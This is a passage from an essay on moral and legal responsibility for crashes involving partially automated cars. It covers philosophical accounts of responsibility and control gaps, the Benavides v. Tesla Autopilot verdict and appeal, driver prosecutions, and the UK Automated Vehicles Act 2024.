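Perhaps the most striking result is that the attentive driver's responsibility rating was still around 70 out of 100, by the model's estimates, although she was doing what the manual required when the car suddenly asked for help. Some participants may have thought that anyone really paying attention would have managed to take over.

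The experiment has several weaknesses. Reduced ability always came with a distraction, so participants may have blamed Robyn for the distraction itself. The published description of the holiday daydream says it lasted "a few seconds", but Beckers and colleagues classed it as a long distraction. If the participants read the same wording, the comparison of short and long distractions is less informative. The question about responsibility deliberately covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility, so a high rating does not necessarily mean strong moral blame. Most participants also had little experience with the technology, as 137 of the 250 recruited never drove partially automated cars and 64 rarely did.

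### Misplaced blame and absent blame

Beckers and colleagues call their result a culpability gap. They start from the principle that people should be held responsible in proportion to their ability to control the outcome. Their participants held Robyn highly responsible even when they thought she could do little to avoid the crash. Beckers and colleagues conclude that people distribute blame unreasonably, because drivers receive most of it for failures that automation makes more likely.

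Beckers and colleagues take the term "culpability gap" from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci but use it for a different problem. In its original sense, the term means that nobody can legitimately be blamed. In the experiment, most of the blame went to one person. If Beckers and colleagues are right that she deserved less, the blame was misplaced, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call scapegoating.

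Misplaced blame and a responsibility gap can occur together. When nobody deserves blame, people may look for a scapegoat, and the driver is an obvious one. But if the manufacturer deserves the blame that Robyn receives, there is no responsibility gap, because someone is responsible and people have blamed the wrong party. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measured whom people blame rather than who deserves it.

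The principle that responsibility should match ability is also harder to apply than it looks. Beckers and colleagues compare the two on a graph, but an ability score of 40 has no natural equivalent on a responsibility scale. They present the comparison as qualitative, and it is best treated that way. It supports the claim that, other things being equal, blame should decrease as ability decreases, but it doesn't establish exactly how much blame Robyn deserved.

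### Whether choosing to use the system makes the blame fair

Other things may not be equal, because the driver chose to use the automation. Many participants said that Robyn chose voluntarily when she bought or drove such a car, and that the manual told her what it required. Matthias's account of ordinary machines, in which operators accept responsibility by switching a machine on, appears to support them.

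A drunk driver is blamed for a crash because of the decision to drink. Similarly, a driver who knows that she must supervise the system and switches it on anyway may not be excused by her reduced ability at the moment of the crash.

This is convincing when the driver makes another bad choice during the trip, such as reading the news at 120 km/h, because she knows she is not supervising and can stop reading. It is less convincing when her mind wanders. Most adults know what alcohol does to their driving, but Beckers and colleagues suggest that drivers may be unaware that watching an automated car can weaken their attention. They did not tell their participants about this effect. A driver who has never heard of it has agreed to supervise without understanding how hard that will be.

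Matthias's account also gives the driver a partial defence. He holds that the operator takes on responsibility because the manual lets her predict and direct what the machine will do. A level 2 manual can warn that the car may miss some vehicles, but not that it will miss this lorry on this bend. That doesn't excuse a driver who refuses to watch the road, because she knows a failure could come at any time. But it makes the handover less like that of a candle, whose behaviour the user can predict quite well.

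The reply is weaker for well-informed drivers. Suppose a driver has read the research, knows that her attention fades after half an hour, and still uses the system for three hours without a break. Like someone who sets out on a long drive while very tired, she deserves some blame for taking the risk. But this is a different fault from seeing the lorry and failing to brake, and perhaps a lesser one if the system is legal and its maker encourages people to use it on long trips.

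The argument from choice also applies to the manufacturer, which chose to sell the system. A large manufacturer can collect data on thousands of drivers, so it can know better than any one customer how often drivers stop paying attention. If choosing to take a known risk makes someone responsible, the driver's choice shows at most that she deserves a share of the blame. It does not explain why the manufacturer should receive so much less.

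## Control gaps understood as unacceptable risk

A carmaker that sells a level 2 system while expecting many customers to stop watching the road puts those customers, pedestrians and other drivers at risk. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argued that there are no responsibility gaps and that the real problem with automated machines is this kind of risk. They called the problem a "control gap", a term that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had used four years earlier for a driver's aim that the vehicle does not serve. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) set out the full argument in *Artificial agents*.

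### Causal control and moral control

In this second sense, an agent has a control gap when its causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Causal control is the power to bring things about. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. This idea comes from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory also underlies the tracking condition. The wording is a little odd, since a fast, heavy car has a great deal of causal control and may still have a gap if nothing suitably guides the use of that power.

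The definition includes the word "emulate" because cars cannot recognise moral reasons. A car emulates moral control if it behaves as though it responded to such reasons, for instance by giving way to a child at a crossing, without understanding why children matter.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to decide how much control is enough, and compare two drivers. One has been drinking, which makes him worse at noticing reasons to slow down and at acting on them in time, so he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The other is sober and careful, but crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She is not to blame, and they conclude that the risk she posed was acceptable, however terrible the result. They generalise that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others.

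The limit may be stricter for machines than for people. Others may forgive drivers for flaws that come with being human. A comparable flaw in a machine deserves less leniency if it is not intrinsic to the machine.

This leaves it unclear where the limit of acceptable risk lies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks find the limit for human drivers by asking which accidents people regard as blameless. That method does not work for cars because, in their view, cars are not proper targets of blame. The two offer no figure or procedure to replace it. Someone, probably a regulator, has to set the acceptable level before anyone can say whether a particular car has a control gap.

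Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mostly discuss machines that nobody supervises, which have only "enablers", meaning their designers, makers and regulators. A level 2 car also has an "operator", its driver. When a machine has an operator, they suggest treating the two as one system that should emulate moral control. A carmaker therefore cannot defend a level 2 system by describing what happens when the driver is perfectly attentive. The risk depends on how drivers actually supervise the car, including those who pay less attention after many trips without problems.

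### A duty that applies before anyone is hurt

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a *duty of moral control*, a second-order duty whose purpose is to put an agent in a position to fulfil its other duties. It resembles the duty of someone with poor eyesight to wear glasses so that she can avoid running people over. With machines, the duty of moral control falls on the enablers. Engineers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine works, and regulators for whether and where people may use it. How much control is enough depends on the setting. Drones might have to keep a certain distance from built-up areas, and by the same reasoning a car could be acceptable on a motorway but have a control gap in a town.

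Enablers can breach this duty without any accident. If a car cannot detect people kneeling in the road, it has a gap from the day it goes on sale, even if it never encounters anyone kneeling. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap *latent*. The enablers are in principle already to blame for the gap, and if the car later injures someone, they are also indirectly to blame for the injury. The driver-centred gap can also pass without harm, but it opens and closes with the driver's attention. This car endangers people kneeling in the road until someone changes the car or restricts its use.

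Gaps of this kind can also excuse people lower in a hierarchy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a badly managed company whose employees make mistakes because they lack supplies or are under too much pressure. The employees have an excuse because these obstacles were beyond their control. A driver whose attention fades because the car leaves her nothing to do is in a partly similar position, but she can switch the system off.

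Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also hold that if a machine has a gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty, but if "risk" means the actual danger, there can be a gap without anyone being at fault. A manufacturer might test its cameras as thoroughly as anyone knows how, and they might still turn out to miss people in a new kind of reflective jacket. The car is dangerous and so has a gap, but nobody has failed, because nobody could have known. If "risk" instead means the danger that careful people could have foreseen, the car has no gap, although it will keep hitting people in those jackets. The first reading is better, because a gap ought to be a reason to recall a car whether or not anyone was careless.

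### The argument that responsibility gaps are incoherent

For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a responsibility gap would be a situation in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that no such situation is possible. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. Nobody can blame any human being for it.
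3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
4. If there is a reason to blame someone, it is possible to do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
6. So statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The first two statements are the two halves of the definition. The third follows from how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, which applies the principle that nobody has a reason to do something impossible. They take this principle, called "reason implies can", from the philosopher Bart Streumer. For example, a driver at 120 km/h who first sees a lorry ten metres ahead can't stop before reaching it, so she has no reason to do so, but she does have a reason to brake as hard as possible.

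Not everyone will accept the principle, because someone who owes money and has none still seems to have a reason to repay it. A defender can answer that the debtor has a reason only to repay what they can and apologise for the rest. It is hard to say which description is right.

Even if the principle is true, it may not support step 4, because "can" is ambiguous. In one sense, people can always blame someone, and the participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment easily blamed Robyn. This doesn't conflict with statement 2, which has to mean that no human *deserves* the blame. To get a contradiction, step 4 must mean that there is a reason to blame only if somebody deserves it. That may well be true, but believers in responsibility gaps deny it, and a principle about what people are able to do does not establish it.

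The argument also moves from human beings to "someone". Many philosophers think that a company can itself be a moral agent. If so, a carmaker might deserve blame for a crash even though none of its employees does, and statements 1 and 2 would both be true. The contradiction that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe therefore requires that only human beings can take the blame. This problem does little damage to their position, because they accept that blaming the company would close such a gap.

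Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between people's firm feelings and the leading theories. This definition avoids the argument because such a mismatch is coherent, and feelings and theories often disagree. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that other conceptions of the gap may be useful, and say that their target is the idea of a shortfall in responsibility itself. To argue against Da Silva's version, they would have to show that the feeling is mistaken.

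### Blameless accidents and indirect blame

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tries to explain the feeling that blame is missing. It argues that people move too quickly from "something terrible happened" to "someone is to blame". It gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage, and it would be strange to add that some blame has gone missing.

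The other mistake is to look for blame only at the scene. The blame can lie in an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver, or with a different person, as when someone sabotages another person's car. So if an automated car hits a cyclist, an engineer in another country may be at fault. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp name designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates.

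On this view, the level 4 shuttle that injured a kneeling repair worker despite every reasonable precaution would simply have had an accident. Himmelreich's test counts the case as a responsibility gap because a human driver would be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the test as an "anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is less like an adult driver than like a young child, who is not blameworthy.

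This is a fair criticism of the test, which assumes that a machine's error must carry as much blame as a person's. But the comparison with children still raises the question of the enablers' responsibility. When a toddler lets go of a pram at the top of a hill, people ask who was supposed to be watching instead of blaming the toddler.

Matthias doubted that engineers can be blamed when a machine learns for itself. But an engineer can be negligent without being able to predict the particular mistake. If she knows that she cannot tell what the system will learn, she has a reason to limit where it drives. If she limits it sensibly and someone is still hurt, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks will say that the harm was blameless. Together, these two points account for nearly every case. The exception is the car with the undetectable camera fault, which poses an unacceptable risk though nobody was negligent.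 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call its crashes blameless too, but then they would have to give up the claim that every gap is due to a failure by the enablers.

MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, object that a low level of risk does not make a particular harm a mere accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible if she does something wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answered the paper's 2024 online version in a footnote. They said that they had never claimed a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do, and that the standard may be higher. But raising the standard does not answer the objection, because some harms will occur under any standard short of perfection.

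They could have replied that the employee is a moral agent and the car isn't, so her responsibility has no counterpart in the car. That seems right about the car, but its maker can still be to blame. Suppose a car is much safer than a human driver overall, but the maker knows that it misreads one type of roadworks and puts off a cheap repair. If the car then kills a worker at such roadworks, its good record elsewhere doesn't make the death a blameless accident. A standard of acceptable risk therefore has to cover each hazard that the maker could reasonably remove, as well as the total risk.

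MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke's own proposal starts from the idea that freedom to act in a society requires the ability to answer for one's actions. Machines lack this ability, so a person who uses one lends it their own right to act and takes on the responsibility. If a passenger buys a ride from a driverless taxi company, the company is the user. In a privately owned car, the user would presumably be whoever switches the system on. The proposal ensures somebody is always responsible, but with partial automation it would put even more blame on drivers, who already get most of it.

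Some also worry that companies could exploit responsibility gaps to avoid blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that setting up a machine to do wrong in order to escape blame is itself blameworthy. They are right, but it is less certain that the people who do this will be held to account. A manager who deserves blame for a crash may never hear from the victim's family, for example. *Find the Gap* uses the term "vulnerability gap" for this problem, in which people inside these organisations are often cut off from those their systems harm and rarely hold positions where they have to answer to them.

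### What is still owed when nobody is to blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, also denies that there is a responsibility gap, but for the opposite reason. He thinks too many people are responsible. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would still behave terribly if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

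Kiener explains this by separating blame from *answerability*. People are answerable for a harm, he argues, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything they should have. The parents may ask the lorry driver to account for what happened, and he owes them a reply. He may say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, and he may also apologise. This argument rests on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today, even for a good reason, now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow.

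If an automated vehicle kills someone, many people could be answerable in this way. Kiener lists the engineers who wrote its control software, the testers, the staff who checked it against regulations, the users, and the designers of the display that shows users what the system is doing.

Kiener disagrees with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks less than he seems to, because they are writing about blame. Even if nobody is to blame for the shuttle accident, a dozen people could still be answerable to the injured worker. Kiener's account therefore gives the worker more than just being told that it was an accident. But he presents it as the best explanation of cases like Williams's, not as a proof, and other philosophers reject it. David Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver isn't answerable, because the child's death doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. The causation requirement is also harder to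 apply to a carmaker. The lorry driver plainly ran over the child, whereas the designer of a warning symbol may have made only a slight difference to whether a driver looked up.

Having many answerable people can itself be a problem. Writing about shared responsibility in general, MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke warn that if everyone is responsible, nobody may be held accountable. Each department can refer the family to the next one. Kiener agrees that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

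Victims may also have trouble understanding what happened to them. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) concerns feelings such as resentment, which people keep or give up as they learn more about whoever harmed them. A cyclist might resent the driver who hit her, then learn that he had swerved to avoid a child, and forgive him. If the car was steering itself, there may be no such motive to discover. The paper calls the resulting confusion a "hermeneutic harm", which adds to the injury and can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could therefore be right about blame without helping this cyclist make sense of the crash. Making cars safer wouldn't help her do so either, though it would mean fewer people in her position.

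Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise attempts to dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem, partly because responsibility includes more than blame. This criticism applies only partly to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who think there is a serious practical problem behind the talk of gaps and confine their argument to blameworthiness. But because of that restriction, their argument does not address gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

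### Veluwenkamp's two replacement concepts

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) compares philosophers' definitions of a responsibility gap for machines and for organisations. He judges the current concept defective, but instead of simply rejecting it, he divides it in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* concerns the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, while a *control misalignment* concerns control itself. He argues that these two concepts give better guidance on assigning blame and distributing control properly.

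The first concept reintroduces a problem that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set aside. They acknowledged that opaque algorithms and divided labour make blame hard to assign, but regarded these as obstacles to knowledge and looked for a deeper problem. Other authors often conflate the two problems. Santoni de Sio and colleagues define responsibility gaps as situations where responsibility is "difficult or impossible" to attribute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which cites Veluwenkamp and Hindriks but keeps the older term, describes a gap in which no one is responsible and then says that it is hard to blame any *one* individual.

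After a crash, the difference determines whether further investigation could identify who is responsible. Suppose an engineer at a supplier hid a failed camera test. There is an epistemic responsibility gap until investigators find the record. In the shuttle case, even a perfect investigation would establish only that nobody was at fault. Describing responsibility as "difficult or impossible" to attribute does not distinguish between these two cases.

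Control misalignment seems to be broader than a shortfall of control, since the wrong party can also have control. Autopilot's maker decided whether the system would work on a highway with crossing traffic, while the driver had to prevent the crash there. If that counts as a misalignment, the concept suits partial automation better than the 2024 definition does. Problems with level 2 cars often come from how the car, its driver and its maker share the work, and an overall measure of risk can hide this.

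### Two cars that separate the two senses

Suppose a car gets its driver home almost without fail. It avoids lorries, keeps its distance and stops at red lights, but it often fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and the driver has stopped watching. Hitting a pedestrian seldom injures the people inside a car, so the car reliably serves the driver's aim of getting home unhurt. There is therefore no control gap on the driver-centred definition, but there clearly is one in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's sense.

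The first verdict changes if the driver, like most drivers, also aims to hurt nobody. The car then fails to serve her aim, and both kinds of gap are present. An indifferent driver has no such aim, but the driver-centred definition can still cover her if it uses normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposed in 2022. Even then, the definition counts the danger to pedestrians only because the driver has reason to care about them, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the danger itself as enough for a control gap.

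The opposite case is a car whose overall risk is acceptable but which sometimes fails its driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators accept one serious crash per 10 million kilometres, and that a level 2 car, as people actually use it, has one per 20 million. One per cent of its distance is on highways with crossing traffic, where it has one per million. Over 20 million kilometres, it therefore has an average of 0.2 serious crashes on those highways and 0.8 everywhere else. Its overall crash rate is half what regulators accept, so judged by its average the car has no gap in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's sense. But on highways with crossing traffic its rate is ten times what they accept, and a driver there who has stopped watching is in a control gap.

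Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that acceptable risk depends on context, and that regulators are responsible for where a machine operates. If risk is measured on those highways alone, the car fails the standard and so has a gap in their sense too. But some difference between the accounts would remain even if regulators banned the system there, because the crash rate on any road averages over attentive and inattentive drivers. If most people supervise well, the rate may be acceptable even while one driver looks at her phone for five minutes and nothing reliably serves her aim.

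The definitions may also differ on whose safety counts. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks refer to risk to *others*, which includes the driver if the agent is the car alone. But if the agent is the car and driver together, as they suggest for machines that still have an operator, the driver's own safety seems not to count, even though the driver died in the 2016 Florida crash. The simplest fix would be to count the risk to drivers as well, at least where a manufacturer has let them believe that the car needs less watching than it does.

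## How the law assigns responsibility while the gap remains

After a crash, courts have to decide who is responsible, even where philosophers disagree about who deserves the blame. Their decision doesn't close the control gap, because it changes neither the car nor the driver's role. In level 2 cars, the driver usually stays legally responsible. Both sides in *Benavides v. Tesla* accepted that rule, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The jury still found Tesla partly at fault, because a driver can share responsibility for a crash with others.

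### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The road has two lanes and is mostly unlit, and people often walk and cars often stop at the roadside. As in the 2016 Florida crash, the software let the driver use automatic steering on a kind of road that Tesla's manual ruled out. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h) while the car kept steering.

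Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended ahead at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not use its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away, and showed only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

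McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he had known that driving safely was his job and that the car would not stop for signs, but he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

The driver had a record of supervising Autopilot poorly. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

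There was a control gap because McGee had handed over the steering and stopped watching, and Tesla had not built the car to deal reliably with what lay ahead. The case is less clear than the 2016 Florida crash because McGee's foot was still on the accelerator. Tesla (2025) made this central to its motion against the verdict, arguing that any other car would also have kept going while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The car responded to McGee's proximal reason, his intention to go faster, but not to his distal reason, his plan to get home safely. Tesla's point therefore fits the idea of a control gap well, but it helps the company more as an argument about causation, because a man who speeds and looks for his phone might have crashed in any car.

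### What each side argued

The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, said that the car lacked three things:

- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for;
- a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

These measures would address different parts of the control gap. Geofencing would have required McGee to steer by hand on Card Sound Road. A camera could have detected that he was looking down, and automatic braking that worked in more situations might have protected the couple whatever he was doing.

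The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Judge Beth Bloom let that claim go to trial partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. She dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She wrote that McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

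Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under both tests, courts judge the design by the technical knowledge of the time when the maker built the product.

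Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any comparable 2019 car with all three features. It also said that its own tests of that year's most advanced cars showed none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating.

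The demand for a car with all three features is rather strict. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways, but only on one Cadillac model. Two of the three features were therefore possible in 2019, though uncommon. The third, braking for obstacles outside the lane, is a harder case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that it would make cars brake more often for hazards that are not there, and that a car behind might then hit them.

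The rule about technical knowledge also means that a car can allow a control gap without being legally defective. If no engineer in 2019 could have made a car brake reliably for a Tahoe parked beyond a junction, the Tesla would not be defective for lacking such braking.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who was not a defendant, and 33% to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

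Before the trial, Judge Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award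 Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because it did nothing reprehensible. Tesla also relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida state appeals court rejected punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief for Tesla on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

If the judgment stands, the law will have assigned responsibility for the crash, but the jury awarded money and did not order Tesla to change the car. The clearest change came about 20 months before the verdict, when Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to improve how they check drivers' attention, after a two-year federal investigation. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the recall software would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot by the day of the crash. If so, the recall narrowed the control gap for drivers like him, although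 it did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The verdict cannot have caused the recall, but the lawsuit was already under way and may have added to the pressure on Tesla.

### Prosecutions of supervising drivers

Criminal cases have focused on the person in the driver's seat. After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the test operator with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year, according to ABC15. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The plea agreement would reduce her offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

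Uber changed its testing more than four years before the guilty plea, so the conviction did not cause the changes. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left automatic emergency braking on. These changes narrowed the gap because the second person could notice if the first was looking at a phone, and the car could brake if neither of them saw a pedestrian.

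The other prosecution involved an ordinary customer's level 2 car. On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that this appeared to be the first felony charge in the United States over a fatal crash involving partial automation.

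The driver pleaded no contest to both counts, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. Instead the court gave him two years' probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. Fortune (2023) reported that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

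The conviction held one person responsible but did not change the car. The crash had more influence because it was among those federal investigators examined before the recall, according to *A Tesla driver to pay $23K in restitution*.

The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning to other users of systems like Autopilot. Such a warning could narrow the gap if it made drivers watch the road more closely. It is most likely to deter deliberate choices, such as streaming a television programme at the wheel, and probably does much less for a driver whose attention drifts after an uneventful hour. The Tesla users whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed already accepted responsibility, but some still relaxed as their trust in the car grew.

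### Whether liability makes carmakers redesign

Suing the maker looks more promising, because the maker can change every car it sells. Economists usually argue for product liability on the grounds that a company will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the damages it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inattentive drivers of one level 2 model cause $300 million of harm a year, and that better cameras would halve that harm for $60 million a year. The cameras are worth fitting, since they prevent $150 million of harm. But if drivers bear all the liability, the cameras save the maker nothing. If the maker bears a third, as Tesla did in the Benavides verdict, they save it only $50 million, so it still has no financial reason to fit them.

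One argument for punitive damages is that many crashes never lead to a payment, so a maker that pays only its exact share in the few cases it loses will pay too little overall. In Benavides, punitive damages raised Tesla's bill from a third of the plaintiffs' losses to almost twice those losses. Even under the limit that the three states proposed, Tesla would pay about 1.3 times the losses. That may look excessive for a company with a third of the fault, but the excess can offset crashes for which a maker pays nothing.

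The trial could also let a jury examine Tesla's internal evidence and compare its marketing with what Autopilot did, which Electrek sees as another benefit. Such evidence can be hard to obtain. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had no such data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved it, and Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. In its motion two months earlier, Tesla pointed out that the court had rejected a claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

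Tesla and the Chamber of Commerce argue that liability will make cars less safe. A maker that offers one new safety feature and is then held liable for not offering three more may offer none. They also say that a feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. The objection has some force, because the jury would have had much less reason to blame Tesla if the Model S had come with no automation.

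If makers responded by dropping automatic steering, the control gap would close because drivers would have to steer. It is less clear that the roads would be safer. The strongest evidence of a safety benefit is for emergency braking and collision warnings, which makers can keep in cars without automatic steering. Liability for automatic steering without adequate supervision therefore need not deprive the public of these features. A court that punished a maker for every crash its emergency braking failed to prevent would create a much worse incentive, to drop emergency braking itself.

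Makers also face less pressure than one large verdict suggests. Fortune noted in 2025 that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victim was outside the car.

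A 2026 settlement likewise left Tesla's share of the fault for a fatal crash undecided. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck that was blocking a California motorway with its lights flashing. The driver died and his brother was seriously injured. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and the driver had generally kept contact with the wheel. A federal judge let the family's misrepresentation claims proceed and found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading". Tesla then settled on undisclosed terms, less than two months before the trial date of 26 October (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, 2026). The family may have received compensation, but because no jury decided the case, other makers cannot learn from it what a court would have required.

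Delay weakens the incentive further. The Benavides crash happened in 2019, the jury decided in 2025, and the appeal continued into 2026. Legislators can also change the rules in the meantime. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

A maker that responds to liability may choose the cheapest response, which could be a clearer warning. This would help a driver who wrongly believes the car will stop for a parked vehicle, but it would do little for a driver who believes the warning and loses concentration anyway. It would also strengthen the maker's defence after the next crash.

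### The user-in-charge in British law

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links responsibility to what the vehicle can do. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Level 2 cars cannot meet this condition because their drivers have to monitor them, so the Act would not have protected McGee if he had crashed on a British road.

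| | Driver of a level 2 car | User-in-charge of an authorised vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Must watch the road? | Yes, all the time | No, but must be able to respond to a request to take over |
| Can commit a driving offence through how the automation drives? | Yes | Generally not, while the feature is driving |
| When does the duty to drive return? | It never left | When the period for taking over ends, or earlier if the user takes control |
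| Who answers to the regulator for the automated driving? | Nobody under this scheme | The company named in the authorisation |

A *user-in-charge* is someone who could control an authorised vehicle from their seat but is not doing so while its self-driving feature is on. If the vehicle speeds or drives carelessly while driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed the offence. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance and roadworthiness. People injured by the vehicle can claim from its insurer under an earlier Act of 2018, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

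The company behind the vehicle, which the Act calls the *authorised self-driving entity*, must keep it to the required standard. Regulators can fine the company, order it to take corrective action, or suspend the authorisation. A jury like the one in Benavides has no such power over a design. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is close to the natural comparison for deciding whether a vehicle reliably serves its driver's aim.

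If the system works as intended, the law excuses people from watching the road only when their vehicle can drive safely without them. Someone reading a book in an authorised car would then face neither a control gap nor legal trouble. But this legal protection does not make the car reliable, and neither does a maker's promise to pay for crashes.

The Act changes less for level 2 drivers, who remain responsible, but it makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to mislead people about whether it can drive itself. Accurate advertising would give drivers less reason to expect too much of a level 2 car, but it cannot keep them attentive for a whole trip. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

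An authorised car hands driving back to its user by issuing what the Act calls a *transition demand*. The car must make the demand noticeable, give the user enough time to prepare, and keep driving safely in the meantime. When the period ends, the user becomes legally responsible for the driving again, even if they are not ready. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiments needed 25.7 seconds to take back control, so a ten-second period would have made that driver liable before they were driving.

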